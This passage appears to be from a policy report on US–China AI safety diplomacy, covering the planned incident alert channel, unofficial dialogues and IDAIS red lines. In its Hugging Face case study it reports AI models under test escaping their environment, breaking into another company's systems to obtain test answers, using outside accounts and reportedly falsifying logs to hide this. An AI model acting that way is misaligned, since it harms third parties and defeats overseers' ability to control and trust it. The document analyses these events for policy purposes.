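Both governments had promised another exchange in or by November, and Bessent had said that the dialogue would advance in Shenzhen. But in early December, The Free Press Journal, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that the status of the dialogue and the alert channel was unclear. Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen.

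One way to reconcile these reports is that the governments may count the presidents' own conversation as the exchange, as The Korea Times had expected. In that case they technically kept the promise, but the meeting lasted an hour and also covered farm goods, tariffs, Iran and Taiwan, which probably left too little time to compare testing methods.

Lower-ranking officials may also have met without announcing it. The Board of Trade, which the two governments set up to manage tariff cuts, held its first meeting by video on 13 November. China's commerce ministry didn't announce the meeting until 19 November, and an AI meeting could have gone unannounced for longer. But Bessent had promised progress in advance and was eager to list achievements afterwards, so he would probably have mentioned a successful session.

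The simplest explanation is that the exchange was delayed. Guo Shan, an economist at the consultancy Hutong Research, told CNA that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably reduced the chance of talks on AI safety. Beijing could see an internal fight in Washington, Guo said, and "they don't really know who they can talk to". Guo is an outsider, but her view is consistent with the lack of any announcement.

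Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported on the day of the Shenzhen meeting that the governments would settle the details of the alert channel in the following days, but no published text shows that they did. Ng described the September agreement in weaker terms than either government had, as an agreement "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism. As of early December, the dialogue has a senior official on each side and a mandate from both presidents. It has had one publicly confirmed session under Trump, in New York, and has no public date for the next.

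### Why economic officials lead the talks

Bessent and He lead the AI talks because they were already leading the trade talks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* named them in May 2025, along with Greer, as the people who would continue the tariff negotiations. By 2026 they had a working relationship, and each could speak for his president. When Trump and Xi wanted officials to discuss AI, adding it to the existing channel was quicker than building a new one.

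The Geneva talks were easy to drop because the diplomats met only to discuss AI, whereas Bessent and He have to keep meeting as long as their countries have tariffs to negotiate. He Lifeng is also much more senior than Yang Tao, and as a vice-premier he can give ministries instructions that a foreign ministry department cannot.

The arrangement also has drawbacks. The two men have to cover soybeans and tariffs as well, which leaves less time for AI, as Xinhua's single sentence about the New York talks suggests. Neither of them regulates AI or tests models. In China the internet regulator does much of that work, and in the United States the government's main centre for testing AI models is part of the Commerce Department. An exchange of testing practices would need people from both agencies.

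The Commerce Department is an awkward partner for Bessent because its head, Howard Lutnick, has favoured selling American chips to China. Bessent takes a harder line and has publicly complained about the department's delays in restricting some chips. Chinese officials are therefore discussing shared AI risks with the cabinet member who is pressing for tighter chip limits, and they may reasonably wonder whether he is trying to manage those risks or China itself.

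The AI talks also depend on the trade relationship. If the truce ended in January and the tariff talks collapsed, the AI dialogue could stop too, without any change in either government's view of AI risk. Ng quotes Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who would judge the summits by whether they create working arrangements that don't need the presidents to settle every dispute. By that standard, the Board of Trade is ahead of the AI dialogue, because it has at least held its own meeting.

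### Why chip controls stay off the agenda

Greer said after the New York talks that American export controls had not been on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI. The Biden administration took the same position in Geneva. American officials don't want to relax the controls in exchange for Chinese cooperation on safety, because they think the United States should have both.

Leaving chips out has made agreement easier. The two countries can warn each other about a runaway AI agent without first settling who may buy which chips, and Chinese officials can take part without appearing to accept the chip controls. The two issues stayed separate even in November, when the new chip rule took effect on the day the presidents met. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures, but the Chinese readout still called for cooperation on AI safety and did not mention chips.

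The drawback is that the dialogue leaves out the Chinese government's main complaint about American AI policy. TC260's safety framework treats cut-off supplies of chips and software as an AI safety risk, so from Beijing's point of view, Washington has excluded part of AI safety from the talks. Chinese negotiators might accept limits on dangerous models in return for more chips, but they cannot propose that trade in the AI dialogue.

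The governments would have to talk about chips if they ever discussed a slowdown. A cap on compute, for instance, would require each side to discuss how much it has. The present agenda suits alerts and perhaps testing, but it would not allow officials to negotiate most of the measures that could verifiably slow development.

The separation is also less complete in practice than Greer's remark suggests, because the same officials handle chips in the rest of the relationship and Trump has adjusted chip policy around his summits. According to CNA, American media reported that he had delayed tougher limits before Shenzhen. "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there," he told reporters.

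Congress could also end the separation without consulting the negotiators. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that the MATCH Act, a bill to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, would probably cross "a pretty big red line" and bring retaliation. In late 2025 China responded to an extension of American export restrictions with sweeping controls on rare earths. Both sides later shelved their measures under the truce. Bessent and He would have to handle both a dispute of that size and the AI talks, so it would be hard to keep the two apart.

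### The next meeting, in Miami

The G20 summit takes place at Trump's Doral resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Trump told Fox News that Xi would come, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα* reports that the Associated Press expects the two men to hold a separate meeting. It would be their fourth since May.

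Neither government is known to have announced plans for AI at that meeting. Trade will probably take up most of it, because the presidents still have to settle the tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what happens to the truce. They could still make progress on AI in little time, for instance by setting a date for the overdue exchange or including the military promise in both countries' readouts, as Biden and Xi did with the nuclear one.

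## How an alert about an AI incident would pass between the governments

The incident alert channel is the most concrete result of the official talks, but neither government has announced that it is running. Bessent's speech of 10 November did not make clear whether the channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, head of the British intelligence service MI6, called for a hotline between the West and China for serious AI incidents. There was still no word that the US–China channel had opened, according to Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*.

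A company or agency would first have to notice an incident, and someone would have to judge that it affects national security. A named office would then warn the other government, which would check that the warning is genuine, and both governments would decide what to do. The governments have published almost nothing about how these steps would work, so most of the detail comes from outside experts.

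### Noticing an incident and deciding that it counts

Governments don't run frontier models, so the developer or the victim will usually notice an incident first. Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents at home. Existing rules are poorly suited to this. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cyber incidents on their own networks, usually within four hours, but the developer of an attacking AI agent may not have to report. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report, but it usually gives them 15 days, and the reports go to a state office.

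In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Information Age reported that the Australian government heard about the breach only in September. Beijing can't count on being alerted the same day if a close American ally had to wait three months.

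Bessent's proposal covered incidents serious enough to be national security events, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Neither government has said which incidents qualify. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face easily meets Triolo's standard but probably not Chan's, because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

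A low threshold for sending alerts would be better at first, since minor warnings give the staff practice and take little effort to send. Later, it could produce so many alerts that people stop reading them. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. In the first hours nobody may know which has happened, so a channel reserved for accidents would leave out the cases where a quick call matters most. Shared definitions, which the Chinese AI expert Gong Ke has called for, would help here.

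### Sending, checking and answering a warning

No public statement explains who would staff the channel. Triolo thinks each country would need dedicated technical staff, either in an existing AI safety institution or in a new regulator. Xiao (2026) suggests in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two countries start with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. She points out that most of the people who understand frontier risks work in companies, universities and specialist groups, while only governments can manage a national crisis. Her proposal would be inexpensive and could start quickly, but choosing the agencies would be awkward. The National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency know a great deal about cyberattacks, but both accused Chinese companies of malicious distillation in September.

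The receiving government would have to check that the message came from the other government, and then that it was true. Nobody has said how it would do either. Fixed terminals, agreed codes and regular test messages can confirm the sender, and they matter more now that anyone can imitate an official's voice with AI. Checking whether the message is true is much harder, because most of the evidence will be the developer's own records. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they were doing at Hugging Face by falsifying logs.

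The governments haven't published rules on what a warning must contain or whether the receiver must reply. At a minimum, the receiver needs to know which systems the incident affects, whether it is still going on, and whom to call to stop it. Sisson thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. For lesser incidents, a promise to acknowledge each message within an hour would be a modest start, so that the sender would know someone had read it.

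Companies have no announced role, although they hold most of the information. According to Stanciuc, Nikkei reported before the September talks that American officials planned to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. The Straits Times called private-sector involvement a key missing element of the alert system.

### The Hugging Face attack with a Chinese victim

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had turned off some safeguards. The models got out of the test environment and onto the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), they guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke into its systems to get them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the intruder had reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials, and that the company had found no tampering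 with the models it offers the public. The company had told law enforcement, but didn't know whose model had attacked it.

Suppose the victim had been a similar Chinese platform and the alert channel had already been open. Some of the real dates below come from a timeline by the security company Rescana.

| July 2026 | What happened | With a Chinese victim |
|---|---|---|
| 9–11 | OpenAI's models try to leave the test environment, then break into Hugging Face | Washington knows nothing and has nothing to send |
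| 13 | Hugging Face contains the attack | Beijing can ask whether the attack is American, but Washington doesn't know |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack publicly | Chinese media and officials start to blame the United States |
| 18–19 | OpenAI finds supporting evidence in its own records | Washington could send its first real warning |
| 21 | OpenAI says its models were responsible | Without a warning, Beijing learns this from a company's website |
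| 28 | OpenAI discloses that the models also used four accounts on other services | Washington has to send a second, fuller warning |

The channel would have been most useful on 13 July. A Chinese platform under attack from computers abroad would probably suspect an American intelligence agency, and Beijing could have used the channel to ask Washington about it before anyone retaliated. But an honest American official would have had to answer "we don't know", which sounds evasive. To give a better answer, Washington would need a way to ask every frontier developer within hours whether any of its agents were missing, and it has announced no such arrangement.

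Accounts differ on how early OpenAI could have raised the alarm. The company says its own security team discovered the activity. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that, according to Reuters' sources, OpenAI was unaware of the attack until Hugging Face published its disclosure. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's team found the evidence only once it had a reason to search, which would fit Rescana's dates. In that case, the United States could not have sent a warning by hotline before 18 July, because no American knew what had happened.

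The government sending the alert would also have to persuade the other that the incident was not a deliberate attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on the day OpenAI came forward that he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A Chinese executive would have less reason to assume good faith, and the Chinese security services would have even less. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way, as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported. OpenAI later brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved. The Chinese government would want such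 an assessment too, but probably from people it had helped to choose, and the work would take weeks.

Repairing the damage would also take longer. OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated together, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face's defenders special access to its models. OpenAI doesn't offer its services in China and would be unlikely to make an exception for a company that Washington might consider a security risk. The facts came out slowly even between two friendly companies. Hugging Face published its 23-page account about two weeks after containing the attack, and OpenAI was still promising its own full version, Fortune (2026) reported.

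China played a small part in the real case. American AI companies' safeguards blocked Hugging Face from using their models to analyse the attack, because the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. Xiao cites this as evidence that international cooperation is important, but it is weak evidence, since Hugging Face needed no help from anyone in China. Open weights would also make some alerts impossible. If somebody in a third country lost control of a downloaded Chinese model, Beijing would have no records to search and might be the last to find out.

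Another near miss falls even further outside the channel described so far. CNN reported that American forces had prepared to seize a Chinese ship because an intelligence report wrongly said it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. An analyst had used a chatbot to write the report, and warplanes were already in the air when officials found the mistake, according to The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo*. No AI system had escaped, and no company had anything to report. China couldn't have asked about a danger it didn't know of, so stopping the seizure depended on American officials checking their own work.

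### Why a government might keep quiet

A government that warns a rival about an AI incident reveals that it has lost control of something, and often what that thing can do. In July an American warning would have revealed that OpenAI had an unreleased model more capable than its public ones. The models involved had used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and a warning detailed enough to help Chinese defenders could have exposed the flaw to Chinese hackers before the company fixed it. Triolo thinks whether the channel survives tense periods depends on how well it protects sensitive information. Chan suggests starting with technical information that gives away little, which is safer but makes each warning less useful.

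Sending an alert also invites blame. A company that admits its agent broke into a foreign network may face lawsuits or a criminal investigation, and its government may face demands for an apology or compensation. Both countries already use each other's security problems in their rivalry. Xiao writes that China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned the model internally. An American official who reads that will wonder whether China would keep a warning confidential. The best remedy is probably a written promise that neither side will treat a prompt warning as an admission of legal guilt, though neither government could promise that the public wouldn't treat it as one.

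Intelligence agencies have a different reason to stay silent, which is that a warning can expose how they got the information. If American spies inside a Chinese company's network learned that one of the company's AI agents had escaped, a warning could spare the company a lot of damage, but it would also reveal that the spies were there. Agencies can sometimes disguise their source, but doing so means leaving out the details that would make the warning believable.

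False warnings are dangerous as well. One sent by mistake could lead the other side to shut down a hospital network or a power company's computers unnecessarily. A government could also attack on purpose and then use the channel to report that an agent had escaped, and the victim would lose hours deciding whether to believe it. Technical evidence would limit this kind of deception, but a government that receives one such lie will probably never trust the channel again.

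### Why some earlier calls got through

The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with several of these problems in the 1971 Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of war. The country whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless. Each had to notify the other if warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference, even before it understood what was happening. Urgent messages could go over their hotline, opened in 1963, which carried written text. Operators on both sides tested it every hour.

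The AI channel has no published equivalent of any of these rules. A treaty on AI would be harder to write, because a misbehaving agent is harder to define than a missing warhead. But the rule about unexplained signs would work well for AI, because it would have covered the attack on Hugging Face from the first day.

Cold War governments were most willing to warn each other when staying silent would have been more dangerous to them. During the 1967 Middle East war, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged American ship, so that the Soviets wouldn't mistake them for an attack. In October 1986, Moscow told Washington about a fire on a Soviet missile submarine near Bermuda within about a day. Months earlier, the Soviet government had kept quiet about the Chernobyl reactor disaster until Swedish detectors picked up the radiation.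 The Americans were likely to find out about the submarine anyway, and Soviet leaders had just learned that concealing an accident could hurt them.

China's record is worse when it considers itself the injured party. The Straits Times reports that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. About 12 hours passed before a Chinese official met the American ambassador, and China held the crew of 24 for 11 days. The presidents already had a direct line, set up in 1998, but the defence ministries didn't open theirs until 2008.

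That second line didn't help in February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. The American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a call straight afterwards, and his Chinese counterpart refused. Beijing later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The equipment worked, so better equipment is not a reason to expect the AI channel to succeed. The two countries' top diplomats had spoken by phone the day before the balloon was shot down, so a civilian AI channel might do better than a military one.

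Such silences are likely for two reasons. Chinese officials on duty often can't say anything until senior leaders have settled on a position, which can take longer than the emergency lasts. Many in Beijing also think that crisis lines make it safer for American forces to operate close to China, and they would rather the risk kept the Americans away.

Chinese officers do talk when they want reassurance. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, the top American officer, called his counterpart Li Zuocheng because intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack. Milley told him that none was coming, and the two spoke again in January 2021 at China's request. If an unknown source attacked a Chinese AI company, Beijing would be in a similar position and might well use the channel to ask questions. It would be less likely to admit that a Chinese agent had caused the damage.

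The two governments could practise by sending test messages every week and rehearsing an invented incident twice a year, with someone from a large AI company taking part on each side. They could also authorise duty staff in advance to acknowledge an alert and pass on basic facts without asking a minister.

### What the channel can do for trust

Sun Chenghao thinks agreed contacts and procedures could help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, sees the dialogue as a confidence-building measure, but thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Both are probably right. A government that receives several accurate warnings has some reason to believe the next one, and it learns who on the other side answers quickly. But it learns little about whether the other country would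 honour a slowdown, since reporting accidents doesn't require either country to develop AI more slowly.

Trump accepted the channel while refusing to slow down. On the day the governments announced it, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he didn't want to open up American technology to China, CBS News reported. The channel doesn't set the United States back in the AI race, and it may prevent a crisis that would interrupt the race. Beijing can reason the same way about its effort to catch up.

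The 1971 agreement did almost nothing to slow the Cold War arms race, and there is little reason to expect more from an AI alert channel. The Soviet Union had about 13,000 nuclear warheads when it signed the agreement and about 40,000 fifteen years later. The agreement may still have been worth having, since an arms race with accident warnings is safer than one without them.

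## Unofficial meetings between scientists and former officials

At least two years before the US and Chinese governments agreed on an alert channel, American and Chinese experts were discussing how a country could prove that an AI accident was not an attack. In one exercise, a weapon from "Green-Land" killed a pilot from "Blue-Land" because of an algorithmic error. The participants quickly saw that in a relationship as tense as the American–Chinese one, nobody would believe the death was an accident unless the country responsible had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and transparency. A former senior American official described the exercise in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024).

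### How the meetings work

Universities, think tanks and foundations usually convene unofficial meetings, and private donors often pay for them. Scientists, scholars, retired officers and former diplomats attend as individuals. They tend to meet in a third country and say little in public. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one such dialogue since 2019, and they published nothing about it for the first few years.

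Chris Meserole, who helped set up that dialogue, thinks privacy and long dinners did much to build trust. He also valued the memos the two teams exchanged before the early rounds, especially those on how AI systems can fail. A country that thinks its rival doesn't understand these failures may decide that its own caution is pointless. The memos showed each team that the other understood them. Information about how AI systems fail is probably safer to share than news about who is ahead. The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman suggests that such news can make competitors skimp on safety.

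People can also be blunt in private. During a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official said that a 75% safety level would do and asked whether that would mean "one dead American". The Americans were shocked, though the former American official who told this story thought the Chinese official might have been joking.

Ideas from these meetings reach governments mostly through personal contacts. Before a round of talks in Thailand in May 2024, the American participants discussed their plans with Pentagon officials and arranged to meet them again afterwards. One participant told DefenseScoop that former officials can tell their old colleagues about the talks over a beer, and hoped that the Chinese participants did the same. Much less is known about how ideas reach the Chinese government.

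Officials can adopt an idea from such a meeting or deny that they had anything to do with it. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that people in government don't have time for 100-hour dialogues and 50-page studies. They rely on outsiders to do that work.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

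Four scientists started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio from Canada, Stuart Russell from the United States, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang from China. The Safe AI Forum, which grew out of the research group FAR.AI, organises the series. Many participants come from Canada, Britain and elsewhere, so the meetings are not strictly US–China. Each one produces a statement that the participants sign.

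| Meeting | Main limits the signatories proposed |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, 31 October 2023 | Immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a red line, including all its copies; proof of safety during training as well as before release |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | No systems that copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |
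| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Developers show their own authorities that they will stay within such red lines; international emergency plans; research on verification |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Red lines that can be verified worldwide, with an international body to coordinate standards; compulsory safety tests and monitoring |
| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Testing and delayed release for models above agreed levels of hacking ability; dangerous biological capabilities only for vetted users |

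The organisers' website, IDAIS, gives the dates and summarises most of the proposals. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* is the source for the Ditchley rules.

None of the five statements calls for a general slowdown. The Beijing red line against autonomous self-improvement comes closest, because it would rule out full recursive self-improvement. The Ditchley rule could also delay a training run if the developer failed to satisfy regulators.

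In London the scientists focused on terrorists and criminals. They warned that people with very few resources would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds that trigger tests and a delayed release, and to put these into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the full text. Both governments could probably accept such a compact more easily than a ban on self-improvement, since neither wants criminals to have these tools.

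The London signatories thought delays were particularly important for open-weight models. Chinese companies make most of the best-known ones, so the Chinese scientists who signed endorsed a rule that would heavily burden their own country's developers.

The series has had better access to officials in China than in the United States. In Beijing in 2024, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, and the organisers say the officials were enthusiastic. In Shanghai they again met senior officials and executives. TMTPost reported that Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary, met guests of the AI conference that week, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who had signed the Shanghai statement. In Venice, the scientists presented their statement to policymakers and to Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. None of the five dialogues took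 place in the United States, whose president opposes a slowdown at least as much as China's leaders do.

Signing a statement is also much easier than getting governments to act on it. In September 2025 more than 200 people, including many earlier IDAIS signatories, asked governments to have enforceable red lines for AI in place by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* predicted that American opposition would probably prevent much concrete progress. With less than a month left before the deadline, the US and Chinese governments have announced no agreement on such red lines.

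### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue deals mainly with military AI. It began after people from Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, at a forum Tsinghua hosted in July 2019. The first round took place that October. Fu and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, led the early rounds, according to the South China Morning Post. By June 2026 the teams had held 14 rounds and published three reports on terminology, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

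The teams spend so much time on terminology because a promise means little if the two sides define its words differently. At their ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, they compared how each government defined six terms, including "autonomy" and "autonomous weapons systems", without trying to force common definitions. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who attended the Thailand talks, said the Americans and Chinese there had been talking past each other about autonomous weapons until both put their definitions in writing. The promise to keep humans involved in "major" military operations, which Scott Bessent reported in November 2026, could also benefit from written definitions.

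Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designs war games for the dialogue. Her scenarios don't reveal which country caused an accident, and at in-person meetings Americans and Chinese sometimes play on the same team. This makes it easier to discuss a danger that both countries share. The two sides have also taken turns writing scenarios, and the differences between those scenarios showed Schneider a good deal about what each side feared most.

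The teams disagree about how capable AI will become. In January 2025 Lu Chuanying, one of the Chinese participants, said that current methods would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). His colleague Xiao Qian said that Chinese experts were fiercely divided on this. Experts who doubt that AGI is coming have less reason to accept limits on building it.

### Former officials and researchers in 2026

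Unofficial contacts became more frequent around the summits of 2026. Three American researchers and policy practitioners visited Shanghai and Beijing from 22 to 28 April, about two weeks before Trump's state visit, to discuss loss of control over AI. They concluded in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* that there was a basis for structured talks that would serve both countries. This was their impression after six days, and they had gone to argue that the risk was serious.

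In July the Asia Society, an American organisation that promotes ties with Asia, held an event in San Francisco where former American officials defended the renewed government talks. Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, said talking to China shows Washington what Chinese developers are doing and where they succeed or fail, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The speakers were advising an American audience, and reports of the event don't describe any exchange with Chinese officials. Former officials can help make talks with China politically acceptable at home, which a closed meeting abroad can't do.

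### Did unofficial meetings produce the nuclear statement?

Participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue cite the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear decisions as a success. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American team, said the teams had agreed on this principle before Biden and Xi endorsed it, according to Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the dialogue, went further and traced the presidents' agreement to the shared glossary.

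The dates support Kahl's version. In spring 2024, at least six months before the presidents met in Lima, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* listed human control over the final decision to use nuclear weapons among the teams' points of agreement. Forrest's version is less convincing because the first six terms the teams discussed dealt with weapons and autonomy in general, and because he has an obvious reason to credit the project he paid for.

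The experts' earlier agreement doesn't prove that they influenced the presidents. Only China's part of the promise was new. According to a news report from the time, *Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide*, Washington had been pressing Beijing for months to drop its resistance to nuclear arms talks. That pressure could have produced the statement without the experts' help. The pressure and the experts' work may both have mattered, since Chinese officials would find it easier to accept a sentence that their own experts had already examined with Americans.

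No official from either government is known to have publicly credited the dialogue while in office, and nearly all the evidence for its influence comes from its participants and funders. The meetings probably made it easier to agree on the statement, but there is no good evidence that the presidents would have failed to do so without them.

An anonymous participant in the Thailand talks made the more modest claim that AI would probably not have been on the agenda when Biden and Xi met in November 2023 if there had been no earlier unofficial meetings. The subject was complicated, and officials needed to feel comfortable with it before recommending it to their leaders. This is plausible, but ChatGPT had drawn the attention of governments around the world to AI that year, so the presidents might well have discussed it anyway.

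There are also signs that the scientists' ideas have spread within China. In September 2024, six months after the Beijing dialogue, TC260's first safety framework mentioned future AI that might copy itself and seek power, two of the dangers in the scientists' red lines. The Carnegie Endowment thinks that concerns about AI safety can spread between political systems and take different forms in each. But these dangers were already well known from published research, so the committee could have learned about them without the dialogue.

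Proof that unofficial meetings influenced policy may take decades to emerge. American and Soviet scientists met at the Pugwash conferences from 1957, and some of the Americans argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race. The Soviet premier rejected that argument in 1967, but his government signed a treaty limiting such defences in 1972. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) traces part of this change to contacts between scientists, using Soviet sources that became available only after the Cold War.

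### What participants proposed for the new official dialogue

As Xi arrived in Washington in September 2026, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua suggested that the two governments name the departments responsible for AI risks, decide which incidents require a warning, and schedule regular discussions between officials and technical experts. His colleague Zhou Bo wanted clear conditions for when one side should contact the other in a crisis, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026).

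American experts made similar suggestions at Brookings on 6 October. Kyle Chan proposed "selective sharing", which could start with incidents that are already public so that nobody would have to negotiate detailed disclosure rules first. Matt Sheehan wanted specialists to compare how they test for loss of control, handle models that detect they are being tested, and build test environments that a model can't escape. He hoped the November meeting would turn the talks into a regular dialogue and create a way to communicate about incidents that cross borders. Chan thought both were feasible, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). By early December, there was no public sign that either had happened.

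Ryan Hass of Brookings, a former White House official, had warned in July about poor preparation. He called the 2024 Geneva talks "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas about the agenda and the likely results. He wanted diplomats to agree on both in advance this time. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that the governments treat the dialogue as a regular exchange of risk assessments and safety methods, with no negotiation.

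None of these proposals would slow AI development. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said at the October event that arms control was not yet a suitable model for talks on AI, because the countries see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. A week later about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, called for stricter measures, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). They wanted an international body to set containment standards for models that can carry out cyberattacks, and wanted developers to keep advanced models off external networks at first. These rules are meant to contain models, though they could delay some work.

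### Objections to the meetings

Critics can fairly complain that the same few people keep meeting. Six people signed all of the first four IDAIS statements: Yao, Bengio, Russell, the governance scholar Gillian Hadfield, Fynn Heide of the Safe AI Forum and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI. Heide and Gleave run organisations behind the series. Fu Ying signed three of the statements and led the early Brookings–Tsinghua rounds. Agreement among people who already agree is weak evidence of their countries' views. Even Dong Ting, who takes part in the Tsinghua dialogue, is wary of such agreement. *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025) describes a succession of conferences that identify shared risks and an "apparent consensus" that hides a deeper problem.

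The usual reply is that trust takes years to build and that new participants at every meeting would prevent it. Xiao Qian also says that the Chinese team draws on a pool of more than 20 experts who meet among themselves between rounds. Both points are reasonable for military talks but less persuasive for talks about frontier models, where the people with the most relevant knowledge work in companies. The first four IDAIS statements list no signatories from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek or Moonshot. *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) also argues for wider participation.

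Chinese participants also depend on their government's tolerance. Staff at leading AI companies need permission to travel, so it helps to meet in Beijing or Shanghai, which spares Chinese participants a trip abroad. Chan says that a "green light from the top" matters a great deal for engagement with China. Foreigners therefore probably meet few Chinese experts whose views would embarrass the government. But this dependence also means that a dialogue that has lasted seven years and 14 rounds has almost certainly had official approval, so the government must see some use in it.

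Participants acknowledge that they don't represent their governments. Schneider said that nobody in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue could speak directly for either country's military. Signing a statement doesn't commit a signatory's employer either. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which Yao also signed, lists affiliations "for identification only".

Signing these statements can have little effect on what a signatory's organization does. In 2024, Zhang Peng signed the Beijing statement against autonomous self-improvement as Zhipu's chief executive, but the company now plans a "fully self-trainable" system. The project might still stay within the statement's red line if people approve each step. The director of CAICT's AI institute signed the Shanghai statement, which says that some AI systems can already undermine human control. A few months later, CAICT gave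 loss of control a medium-to-low priority in a report.

The meetings may also give away information. The former American official told DefenseScoop that somebody at every meeting was surely there to collect intelligence. The official wasn't worried, because the Americans wanted to share safety information and a Chinese intelligence report would deliver it faster. Chu's remarks in San Francisco would be less reassuring to a Chinese reader, since she spoke of understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them.

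The risk of sharing information depends on the subject. Discussing definitions and hypothetical accidents reveals little that a rival could use, and both sides benefit if the other's weapons are less likely to misfire. The exchange on test environments Sheehan suggests would need more care, because a detailed account of how a company contains its models could also help an attacker find weak points.

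## Limits that Chinese experts say they could accept, and how to check them

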